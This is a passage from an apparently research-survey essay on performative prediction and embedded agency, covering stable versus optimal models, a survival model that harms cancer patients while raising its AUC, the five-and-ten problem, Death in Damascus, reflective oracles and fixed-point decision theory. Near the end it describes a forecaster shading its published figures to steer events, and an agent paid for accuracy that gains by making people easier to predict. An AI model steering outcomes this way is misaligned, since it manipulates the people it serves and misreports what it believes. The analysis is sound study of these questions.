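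In the exam example, the stable model is almost as good as the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss has curvature γ and the data have sensitivity ε, the two models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. But this bound can be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a case in which retraining converges, but the only stable model is the worst one available.

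A bookshop illustrates the construction. The shop gives poetry θ metres of shelf, up to 10. Customers' interest in poetry is z = 0.75θ, because they buy more of what they see. The profit is θz − θ²/2, and the loss is the negative of the profit. The manager measures z, treats it as fixed, and calculates that the best shelf length is θ = z.

| Round | Shelf length (θ) | Measured interest (z) | Profit |
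|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The manager's answer is right every time for the interest just measured, but the shop ends up with no poetry and no profit, when a full 10-metre shelf would have earned 25. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas make sense outside it.

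Here the smoothness β and the curvature γ are both 1, so retraining converges if ε is below γ/β = 1. The stable point is the worst one if ε is above 0.5, so both conditions hold at ε = 0.75. The limit on the distance between the two models doesn't narrow down where the optimum is, because it only guarantees that the optimum is within 15 metres of the stable point, and the shelf is 10 metres long. If the shop had more space, the lost profit could be arbitrarily large.

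Miller and colleagues prove that performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold, and the reaction satisfies mixture dominance. This condition means that, for any fixed model, the expected loss on data produced by using a blend of two models is no higher than on a random mixture of the data that the two models produce separately. A convex risk has no local minimum that isn't also a global minimum, so a learner that keeps moving downhill approaches the optimum. For some simple reactions, such as a shift of the outcome in proportion to θ, the risk can be convex however strong the reaction is.

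To find changes that lower performative risk, a learner needs information about how the environment reacts to its model, which retraining does not use. Miller and colleagues propose that the learner first deploy a variety of models, estimate the reaction from the results, and then choose the model that would be best if the estimate were correct. If the bookshop's manager knows that interest is proportional to shelf length, trying one length is enough to find the factor of 0.75 and see that a longer shelf brings more profit.

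Such trials are rare outside simulations. In their 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no real-world dataset that recorded how a population reacted to a range of models. Collecting one could be expensive or unethical, and the dataset would cover only the models tried.

### Passing the tests with a high loss

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a predictor is performatively stable if it passes a suitable set of calibration tests, which compare predictions with what happens. A learner that aims for calibration therefore reaches a stable predictor, but not necessarily an optimal one.

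Such a predictor can have almost the highest possible loss even where no single forecast is correct. Suppose that announcing a probability of 50% or less makes the true probability one percentage point higher than announced, and announcing anything above 50% makes it one point lower. If a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a figure just above it, as in the epidemic example, the errors cancel on average. They also nearly cancel in any test that responds continuously to the announced figure, because the two figures are almost equal.

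The outcomes then look as if they were drawn from the forecaster's own probabilities, and an observer might conclude that the forecasts did not influence them. But the expected squared error is 0.25, the same as for predicting 50% for a fair coin flip and within about 0.0001 of the worst possible. A forecaster who always announced 0% would cause the event 1% of the time and have an expected squared error of only 0.01.

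### An accurate model that harms patients

In medicine, accurate predictions can lead to decisions that shorten patients' lives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who would benefit.

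Hospitals commonly judge such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gave a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every survivor above every patient who died scores 1. Suppose that equal numbers of patients have fast-growing and slow-growing tumours, and that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours but leaves it at 60% for slow-growing ones.

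| | Treat everyone | Treat slow-growing tumours only | Treat fast-growing tumours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The model's policy causes 100 extra deaths per 1,000 patients over six months, and it raises the model's AUC. Treating only fast-growing tumours would have spared half of the patients the side effects without causing any extra deaths, but the AUC would have stayed at 0.60.

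Van Amsterdam and colleagues give formal conditions for this combination. A model uses a yes-or-no feature X to predict a yes-or-no outcome Y, and doctors treat the patients whose predicted probability of Y = 1 is above a threshold. Before the model, they treated everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall once doctors use it, and harmful to a group if that group's outcomes get worse. Then:

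- The model is self-fulfilling if the treatment does not lower the probability of Y = 1 in either group, provided that no group's outcome is certain.
- If Y = 1 is the good outcome, the model harms a group exactly when it leads doctors to withdraw a treatment that was helping the group or to introduce one that hurts it.

The radiotherapy model meets both conditions. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past patients, so a good score on historical data, even from another hospital, does not guarantee that using the model will help. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

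Because only one group's treatment changes, a change in the AUC reveals whether the policy helped, as long as we know what doctors did before:

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to survive | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to survive | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk of a heart attack | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
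| Patients at high risk of a heart attack | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row includes cases where a useful model appears to be failing. If doctors start giving an effective drug to high-risk patients, those patients have fewer heart attacks and become harder to tell apart from the rest. This lowers the AUC, so a hospital that monitors only the AUC might withdraw a model that saves lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging past deployments. It also doesn't apply when, as is common, doctors were already treating some patients and not others.

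The radiotherapy model would have failed a calibration check after deployment, since it predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. But a model that led to better treatment would fail the same check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model in this setting can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it changed no group's treatment, or changed treatment only in a group where the treatment has no effect.

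Retraining the model would stop the alarm but would not help the patients. The new model would predict 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. With a threshold of 50%, doctors would keep treating the same patients, and the recorded survival rates would match both predictions. The model would then be calibrated and performatively stable even though avoidable deaths continued.

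To choose well, the hospital needs a conditional forecast of survival with and without radiotherapy for each type of tumour. It cannot get one from its own records, because it treated everyone and never saw what happens without treatment. It could instead use randomised trials, or records from elsewhere that include every factor that influenced both treatment and survival. To test whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. Simply comparing outcomes before and after deployment could mix the model's effect with the effects of other changes at the hospital. They note that guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring such software focuses on predictive performance.

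### Policies that change their environment

The distinction between stable and optimal also applies to agents that learn policies. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in different states and learns a policy that earns a high total reward. The standard theory assumes that the policy affects which states the agent visits but doesn't change the rewards or the probabilities of moving between states. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) allow the policy to change both. For example, when a recommendation system changes its policy, its users may respond differently to the same recommendation.

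Let V(π, π′) be the expected total reward of policy π in the environment that policy π′ produces. A policy π is performatively stable if no alternative does better in the environment that π produces, meaning V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every π′. It is performatively optimal if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every π′, where each policy is evaluated in the environment it produces.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* includes an example with two actions in which always choosing one action is stable, but choosing the other a quarter of the time earns more. A farm can have the same pattern. Suppose a farmer plants clover on a share θ of the land and wheat on the rest. Clover enriches the soil, so the profit per hectare of wheat is 0.5 + 0.4θ. Growing more clover lowers its local price, so its profit per hectare is 0.5 − 0.4θ. The average profit is

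θ(0.5 − 0.4θ) + (1 − θ)(0.5 + 0.4θ) = 0.5 + 0.4θ − 0.8θ²,

which is highest at θ = 0.25, where it is 0.55. At that point, wheat earns 0.6 per hectare and clover earns 0.4. A farmer who takes these figures as fixed will plant only wheat and expect 0.6, but will get 0.5 once the soil deteriorates. Planting only wheat is stable, because without any clover both crops would earn 0.5 and the farmer sees no reason to switch.

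In some environments, even stability is hard to reach. A forecaster can avoid the need for continuous reactions by choosing at random between forecasts, and Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether an agent can do the same with policies. The answer depends on how one weights states when measuring the advantage of an alternative policy. Local stability weights each state by how often the agent's current policies visit it, so potential gains in rarely visited states count for little. By randomizing, an agent can always get close to local stability, even if the environment reacts discontinuously. Global stability weights each state by how often the alternative would visit it. Mandal constructs an environment in which a locally stable mixture of policies exists but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.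 Neither kind of stability accounts for how the environment would react to the alternative, so neither implies optimality.

### Searching for the optimal policy

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give a method that aims directly at the optimal policy. The agent makes a small random change to its current policy, deploys the changed policy, and measures the reward in the resulting environment. It then does the same with the opposite change. The difference between the two rewards estimates how much a change in that direction helps, including its effect on the environment. The agent averages these estimates over many random directions, moves its policy a small step towards higher reward, and repeats the process.

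Suppose 10% of the farm is planted with clover. Wheat earns 0.54 per hectare and clover 0.46, so a farmer who takes these profits as fixed would stop planting clover. A farmer who follows Chen and Huang's approach might instead try planting 5% and 15% clover, wait for the soil and the price to adjust, and find average profits of 0.518 and 0.542. The higher profit at 15% is a reason to plant more clover.

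The method does not need a formula for the reaction, but the proof that it finds the optimal policy relies on several assumptions:

- Rewards and transition probabilities change by a limited amount when the policy changes, and the rate of change itself varies smoothly. This excludes reactions with a threshold, like that of the officials in the epidemic example.
- Every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.
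- The agent's objective includes a bonus for choosing actions at random, and this bonus is large enough to outweigh the effects of the environment's reaction.

The agent must know the values of these limits, because the step sizes in the proof depend on them. The bonus also changes the goal. On the farm, a bonus of 0.1 times the policy's entropy, a standard measure of randomness, would move the best share of clover from 25% to about 30%. If the bonus is smaller than the proof requires, the method still finds a policy that no small change would improve, but a very different policy might be better.

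The number of trials is another obstacle. The guarantee requires about 10,000 times as many policy evaluations, plus a logarithmic factor that adds slightly more, to bring the policy ten times closer to the optimal reward. In Chen and Huang's experiments, the method found better policies than repeated retraining, but these were simulations, where trials are easy to run. Each trial also has to last until the environment has finished reacting. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of a change in a navigation system, whereas a bank may have to wait years for loan applicants to adapt to a new model.

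## How can an agent predict its own action while still choosing it?

The farmer who compares 5% with 15% clover treats the planting decision as an input and predicts only how the soil and the market will respond. But a complete model of the farm would include the farmer, so it would also predict the share of clover. A farmer who consulted it before deciding would find a forecast of their own choice.

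In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call an agent "embedded" if it is part of the world it reasons about. They contrast it with a video game player, who can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses with the best result. An embedded agent has no such function. Its action is one more fact about the world, and it will take only one of the actions it is comparing, so it is unclear what makes a claim about the others true.

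### A proof that justifies taking the smaller bill

The five-and-ten problem shows how badly this can go even in a trivial case. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Suppose it knows that it will take the $10. It then gives taking the $5 a probability of zero, and the usual formula for a conditional probability breaks down:

P(outcome \| take $5) = P(outcome and take $5) / P(take $5) = 0/0.

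An agent that uses logic instead of probability avoids dividing by zero but has a worse problem. Suppose the agent and its world are two short programs, and the agent knows the code of both. The agent can take $5 or $10, and the world pays out whatever it takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though an observer can see that the $10 pays more.

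The explanation relies on two facts from logic. The first is that an "if–then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if I take $10, I get $0" is true of any agent that doesn't take the $10. The second is Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

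1. Assume that P is provable.
2. The agent then finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Hence, if P is provable, P is true.
6. The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning, because it has the code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
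7. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

No step in the proof contains a mistake, and thinking for longer doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious because the agent rejects the $10 based on a statement that is true only because the agent rejects the $10.

Some repairs work only in easy cases. For example, an agent could look for the shortest proof of any such statement and take the bill with the better outcome according to that statement. In this simple world it would take the $10, because it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if someone replaces the world's program with one that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the spurious proof can again be the shortest, because it bypasses the complicated part.

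Adding uncertainty often fails too. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason the same way about the case in which it does. Uncertainty about its hardware leads the agent to give every action some probability, but doesn't ensure that it forecasts each action's results sensibly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Whatever is actually on the road to the right, the agent expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning.

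People seem to escape this problem. In an online discussion of *Decision Theory* (2018), by Demski and Garrabrant, Demski suggests that someone who knows they will take the $10 might also hold absurd beliefs about taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to do so. These beliefs are harmless because they concern the worse option, but a formal reasoner can hold an equally absurd belief about the better one.

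Garrabrant mentions a remedy called the chicken rule: if an agent proves that it will take an action, it takes a different one. Given enough time, an agent that follows this rule proves that each bill pays its face value. The rule assumes that the proof system proves every consequence of what it has already proved. A system that misses some consequences might prove "I take $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take $5", and the rule could then fail to block the spurious argument.

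The agent can also try each action occasionally, at random, and learn how good the results are. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment, since otherwise it could treat the results as irrelevant to its ordinary choices. Garrabrant notes that some experiments, such as the agent shutting itself off, are irreversible. A random act can also have different consequences from a deliberate one. Suppose an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character is hiring a security guard. The interviewer might not foresee a random theft, so a candidate who experimented with stealing could get the job and profit from the theft, but the interviewer would reject a candidate disposed to steal routinely.

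### When an agent takes its own action as evidence

A probabilistic agent can also go wrong by learning from what it has just done. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew. In every recording the opened box holds the prize, so the model gives P(prize \| box 1 opened) = 1, which is a perfect forecast when the expert is choosing.

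Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. If it then treats its own pick as evidence, as it did the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked, although the true probability is one half.

Let θ be the location of the prize, a the choice and o what the chooser finds. The two ways of updating differ by one factor:

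P(θ \| a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a \| θ) × P(o \| θ, a)

P(θ \| do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o \| θ, a)

The factor P(a \| θ) is the evidence about θ that an action would provide if the person choosing it knew θ. An agent that doesn't know θ provides no such evidence by choosing, so the factor is removed by treating the action as an intervention. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

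The error can build up over repeated choices. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, and the model names a box three times before anyone opens one. If it names box 1 each time and treats these choices as evidence, its probability for box 1 rises from 50% to 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a language model that wrongly states that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own statement as fact.

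The two updates agree if the model's inputs include everything the expert saw. The problem rarely comes up in control theory and reinforcement learning, because the agent sets the action and the model doesn't assign it a probability. But intervening correctly requires knowing what causes what. If the choice of box determined where the prize went, the agent's choice would be real information about the prize.

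An intervention also solves the five-and-ten problem, since the agent gets $10 in a world where someone sets its action to "take $10". This works only because we have already marked which part of the world is the agent's action, which is harder to do when something else in the world depends on the same decision.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes, and it normally recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what you should expect when you learn that you have taken it, and it recommends taking only the opaque box.

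Wolfgang Spohn defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for decades, then changed his mind without giving up causal decision theory. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) uses what he calls reflexive decision models, which include the agent's decision as a variable separate from the act it causes. If the predictor responds to the decision itself, or to a standing commitment, then the decision causes both the prediction and the act, so deciding to take one box helps to bring about the million.

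Spohn compares two imaginary worlds in which smoking is harmless but has the same correlation with cancer. In one, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone with the desire may as well smoke, because abstaining won't change the gene. In the other, the desire itself causes cancer, so a rational person would avoid having it and therefore would not smoke. Spohn admits that the weak point of his solution to Newcomb's problem is that it requires people to have been committed to one box all along, perhaps without ever having thought about it.

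### Can a deliberating agent give odds on its own choice?

An agent whose model includes its own decision as a variable seems to need a probability for that decision, but some philosophers deny that it can have one. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that people who are choosing do not give any of their options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that they give their options no probabilities at all, so a woman choosing between two jobs cannot think it 70% likely that she will take the first. Isaac Levi defended the strong thesis, as did Spohn in his earlier work.

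Their arguments start from bets. If someone thinks $45 is a fair price for a bet that pays $100 when an event happens, we can take their probability for the event to be 45%. In 1977 Spohn argued that this measure fails for one's own acts. As Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument, the appeal of a bet on one's own act depends on the net gain and not on the odds. Suppose the woman values job A at 10 units and job B at 12. She should accept a bet on her taking A if she stands to gain more than 2, because she can then take A and collect. She will refuse to pay 1 for a bet that returns 2, but she will pay 97 for a bet that returns 100. Refusing the first bet suggests that her probability of taking A is at most 50%, while accepting the second suggests that it is at least 97%, so no single probability fits both choices.

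Levi (2007) argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that an agent who prefers job B to job A should be willing to pay any price up to the full payout for a bet that she will take B, because she can make sure of winning it. If her betting rates are her probabilities, she is certain that she will take B. Job A is then no longer a serious possibility, and she has nothing left to decide. The same would hold for every choice, so principles of rational choice would never rule out an option that was really open. Levi calls probabilities for one's own acts "a useless epiphenomenon" as far as deliberation goes, though he doesn't think they are contradictory.

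Rabinowicz replies that an agent's willingness to take B and bet on it, as a package, differs from her willingness to bet on B alone. If she has any doubt that she will take B, paying as much for the bet as it could return risks a loss with no possible gain. Levi answers that the package is, by assumption, hers to choose, and that someone who must bet on an act without controlling it is observing rather than deliberating.

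The philosopher James Joyce defends act probabilities on other grounds. He agrees that people's beliefs about their own acts don't help justify those acts, but thinks the beliefs are needed to explain how the acts come about. People can't see themselves as free to do something, he argues, unless they believe that deciding to do it will cause them to do it, and they can't reach a decision without forming a belief about what they have decided. He thinks such beliefs look paradoxical because they are self-fulfilling. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) also rejects the main arguments for the strong thesis and suggests several uses for act probabilities. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price trace part of the dispute to different meanings of "credence", the usual term for a personal probability.

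It is also disputed how much depends on the answer. Game theorists often assume that all players know that they themselves are rational, which implies that they know they won't take certain options. Evidential decision theory uses probabilities conditional on acts, and the textbook definition of these divides by the probability of the act. Rabinowicz thinks both theories could mostly manage without act probabilities, since a person might hold a conditional probability directly. But he points out that enough conditional probabilities fix the rest. Suppose a woman thinks that a friend's guess about whether she will order tea or coffee is right 90% of the time, whichever she orders and whichever the friend guesses. Then

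P(tea) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(guess tea) and P(guess tea) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(tea),

and the only solution is P(tea) = 0.5. She has committed herself to a probability for her own order without ever considering it directly.

The betting arguments show that bets are a poor measure of act probabilities, because offering a bet changes the agent's reasons for acting, but they don't show that agents have no such probabilities. Levi's objection that these probabilities are useless is stronger. It is plausible when nothing outside the agent depends on which way the agent is leaning, but much less so when something does.

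### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought an old story of this kind into decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, either in Damascus or in Aleppo. Death has already forecast where the man will be and will wait there. The man survives if he is in the other town. Suppose the forecast is right 90% of the time, whichever town he ends up in. If he goes to Aleppo with probability p, Death waits there with probability

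0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as settled, though unknown. Going to Aleppo then saves the man with probability 0.9 − 0.8p, and staying saves him with probability 0.1 + 0.8p.

| Probability of going (p) | Chance that Death is in Aleppo | Chance of surviving by going | Chance of surviving by staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
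| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Leaning towards either going to Aleppo or staying gives him a reason to do the other. The two options are equally good only at p = 0.5. If the journey is as bad as losing 0.2 lives, going is worth 0.7 − 0.8p, and the options are equally good at p = 0.375, where each is worth 0.4.

In 1990, Brian Skyrms proposed treating deliberation as a process that can settle at such a point. The agent works out what each option is worth given its current inclination, shifts a little towards the better one, and repeats. Suppose the man changes p each time by half the difference in value between going and staying. In the case with the costly journey, if p starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.48, then 0.396, then 0.379, and approaches 0.375. As with repeated corrections to a forecast, steps that are too large would overshoot. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce later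 built this idea into causal decision theory by requiring an agent to act only on probabilities that have reached equilibrium. Arntzenius takes the outcome of deliberation to be the probabilities themselves, while Joyce holds that the options are equally good at equilibrium, so the man may pick either.

Critics object that the equilibrium makes the man overestimate his chance of survival. Without the travel cost, he calculates a 50% chance, but if Death forecasts his final act with 90% accuracy, his chance is 10% whatever he does. Arif Ahmed strengthened the objection by adding a coin whose fall Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide would raise the man's chance of survival to 50%, but at equilibrium he already values each option at 50%, so he would refuse to pay even a small fee for it. A causal theorist can reply that the coin doesn't move Death, who is already in one town or the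 other, but men who paid for the coin would still survive five times as often as men who chose for themselves.

The equilibrium fits better if Death forecasts only the probability p and cannot foresee the result of a random draw. The man's odds are then what he calculates, but the equilibrium may not be the best he can do. With the costly journey, a policy of going with probability p is worth

p(0.7 − 0.8p) + (1 − p)(0.1 + 0.8p) = 0.1 + 1.4p − 1.6p².

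This peaks at about 0.406, when p = 0.4375, compared with 0.400 at the equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore performatively stable but not performatively optimal. At p = 0.4375, a man who took Death's location as given would assign a value of 0.45 to staying and 0.35 to going, so he would drift back to the equilibrium at 0.375.

When there are several equilibria, the result also depends on where deliberation starts. Suppose Death is replaced by a benefactor who leaves a gift in the town where he expects the man to be, worth 1 in Aleppo and 0.5 in Damascus. Going to Aleppo is now worth 0.1 + 0.8p, and staying in Damascus is worth 0.45 − 0.4p. A man who starts with p below about 0.29 ends up deciding to stay and can expect 0.45, while a man who was set on Aleppo could expect 0.9.

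### Oracles that answer at random

The story doesn't explain how Death predicts what the man will do. If both are computer programs and each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. Even a device that could always produce an answer would be wrong about a program that queries the device for the program's own next output and then outputs the opposite.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction by allowing some of an oracle's answers to be random. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot. Theirs answers whether the probability that a program M outputs 1 is greater than a number q, where M may itself consult the oracle. The answer must be yes if the probability is greater than q and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer yes with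 any probability.

The contrary program asks an oracle whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Officials made a correct epidemic forecast possible in much the same way, by imposing distancing with a probability that rose gradually with the forecast. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently for programs that are sure to finish.

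An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, numbered 0 and 1. It scales the value of each outcome to lie between 0 and 1 and writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the values of the actions. This probability is more than one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is more than one half. If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with values of 1 and 0.75, the probability is 0.375. The oracle answers no, and the agent takes the $20.

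When several such agents meet, they always play a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Death is a program that asks the oracle the same question as the man, receives an independent answer, and goes to the wrong town one time in ten. With the costly journey, the man goes to Aleppo with probability 0.375 under the only consistent oracle. Neither he nor Death has to adjust step by step to reach this probability.

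The construction solves the five-and-ten problem by assumption, because the agent receives in advance a function that gives the outcome of each action, including those it won't take. All the agents must also consult the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this requirement as hard to justify for real agents. Since every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some oracle, agents who share an oracle have in effect already agreed on which equilibrium to play. The same paper gives slightly more reason for hope about computing the oracle's answers, because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though it may never be able to detect that it has settled.

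### One model for the agent and its world

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, don't give the agent a function from actions to outcomes. Their embedded Bayesian agent considers many hypotheses about the whole universe, itself included. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for what the agent will do next as well as for what it will observe. The agent weights the hypotheses by how well they have predicted both, and the weighted mixture supplies two forecasts:

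- a self-model, P(next action \| history);
- an environment model, P(next observation \| history, next action).

After acting, the agent updates its weights using its own action and then what it observes. In one version, the agent chooses only its present action and uses its self-model to predict its later choices. As the agent keeps choosing well, the self-model learns from those choices and predicts better ones in future.

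The agent compares actions by conditioning on them, as evidential decision theory recommends. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent gives 40% weight to universes in which both players cooperate, 40% to universes in which both defect, and 20% to universes in which each tosses a coin. If it cooperates, the other player has a 90% chance of having done the same, and the agent expects 1.8. If it defects, the other player has a 10% chance of having cooperated, and the agent expects 1.2, so it cooperates. An agent that treated its action as an intervention would put the other player's chance of cooperating at 50% either way. It would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect.

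This is the same step that produced the delusion about the prize and the frog. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an intervention suits an agent that stands outside the system it models, but that when the agent's deliberation is part of the system, cutting the action off from its causes discards evidence about similar agents. Whether the step misleads an agent depends largely on which hypotheses the agent considers. The imitator went wrong because it only considered choosers who knew where the prize was. If it had also considered a chooser who guesses, finding the frog a few times would have taught it that its own picks were not evidence of where the prize was.

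Two conditions make the approach work. A "grain of uncertainty" means that the agent gives every action a nonzero probability after every history, which prevents division by zero. A "grain of truth" means that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, which makes its forecasts converge on the truth. The second condition is hard for an embedded agent to meet because the true universe contains the agent's own policy, which depends on the hypotheses, so adding the policy to them changes the policy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable sets of hypotheses exist, using either reflective oracles or a predictor they designed, whose hypotheses include programs that call the predictor itself.

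Convergence doesn't guarantee good choices, because the agent learns the consequences only of actions it takes. If it believes that departing from its usual policy would be strong evidence that it lives in a bad universe, it never departs, and so never corrects the belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best. An agent could therefore keep taking the $5 forever while accurately predicting everything it sees. Deliberately experimenting with other actions would correct the belief, but it can also do lasting damage.

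In Damascus, an agent that expects a 90% chance of meeting Death in whichever town it chooses would value staying at 0.1 and the costly journey at −0.1, so it would stay at home and probably die.

### Actions as beliefs that fulfil themselves

Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which Demski developed with Garrabrant and several others, does not treat actions as a separate category. The agent starts with a reaction function for its own beliefs, b, which gives, for any set of probabilities P the agent might adopt, the probabilities that would be correct if it adopted them. The agent must adopt self-consistent beliefs, meaning that b(P) = P, and it chooses those with the highest expected utility. If b is continuous, at least one self-consistent set of beliefs exists, by the same kind of argument as for public forecasts.

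In an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, a man is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence. Every level of confidence is self-consistent, and under FixDT he should be certain that he will make it. Ordinary actions work the same way if the agent's body follows its beliefs. Suppose a robot's hand takes whichever bill the robot is sure it will take. "I will take the $5 and get $5" and "I will take the $10 and get $10" are both self-fulfilling, and the robot adopts the second because it is worth more. Joyce's claim that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling is literally true of this robot, because its beliefs control its hand.

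If the man in Damascus goes to Aleppo with exactly the probability he assigns to going, and Death forecasts only that probability, then every value of that probability is self-consistent. FixDT selects 0.4375, the performatively optimal value, while agents with a reflective oracle would settle on 0.375.

This requires b to be correct, and Demski doubts that an agent could learn a correct b. Suppose a robot's motor runs if the robot believes it will run and stays off if the robot believes it will stay off. A mistaken b might shift any belief halfway towards "the motor stays off", which leaves "off" as the only self-consistent belief. The robot adopts that belief, and the motor stays off. The correct b also predicts this, so the robot gets no evidence of its mistake. To test whether the motor would run, the robot would have to believe that it will, but the theory forbids this because the robot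 considers that belief false.

A self-consistent belief is easier to learn when an agent with a nearby belief sees outcomes that are closer to the self-consistent one, because correcting its belief to match them then moves it in that direction. But beliefs that are easy to learn this way aren't necessarily good. Demski imagines a news service that forecasts bank runs and finds that about 5% more occur each week than it forecast. A forecast of no runs would be self-consistent, but honest corrections move the service away from it, as they did for the newspaper that forecast withdrawals. The service could publish figures 10% below its honest estimate, which would help until its readers noticed and added the 10% back.

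## Does rewarding accuracy give an agent a reason to steer events?

A news service that shades its forecasts to prevent bank runs is steering events on purpose. A service paid only for accuracy has no stake in whether banks survive, but if depositors react to its forecasts, it can earn more by publishing forecasts that make depositors easier to predict.

### Why honesty normally pays

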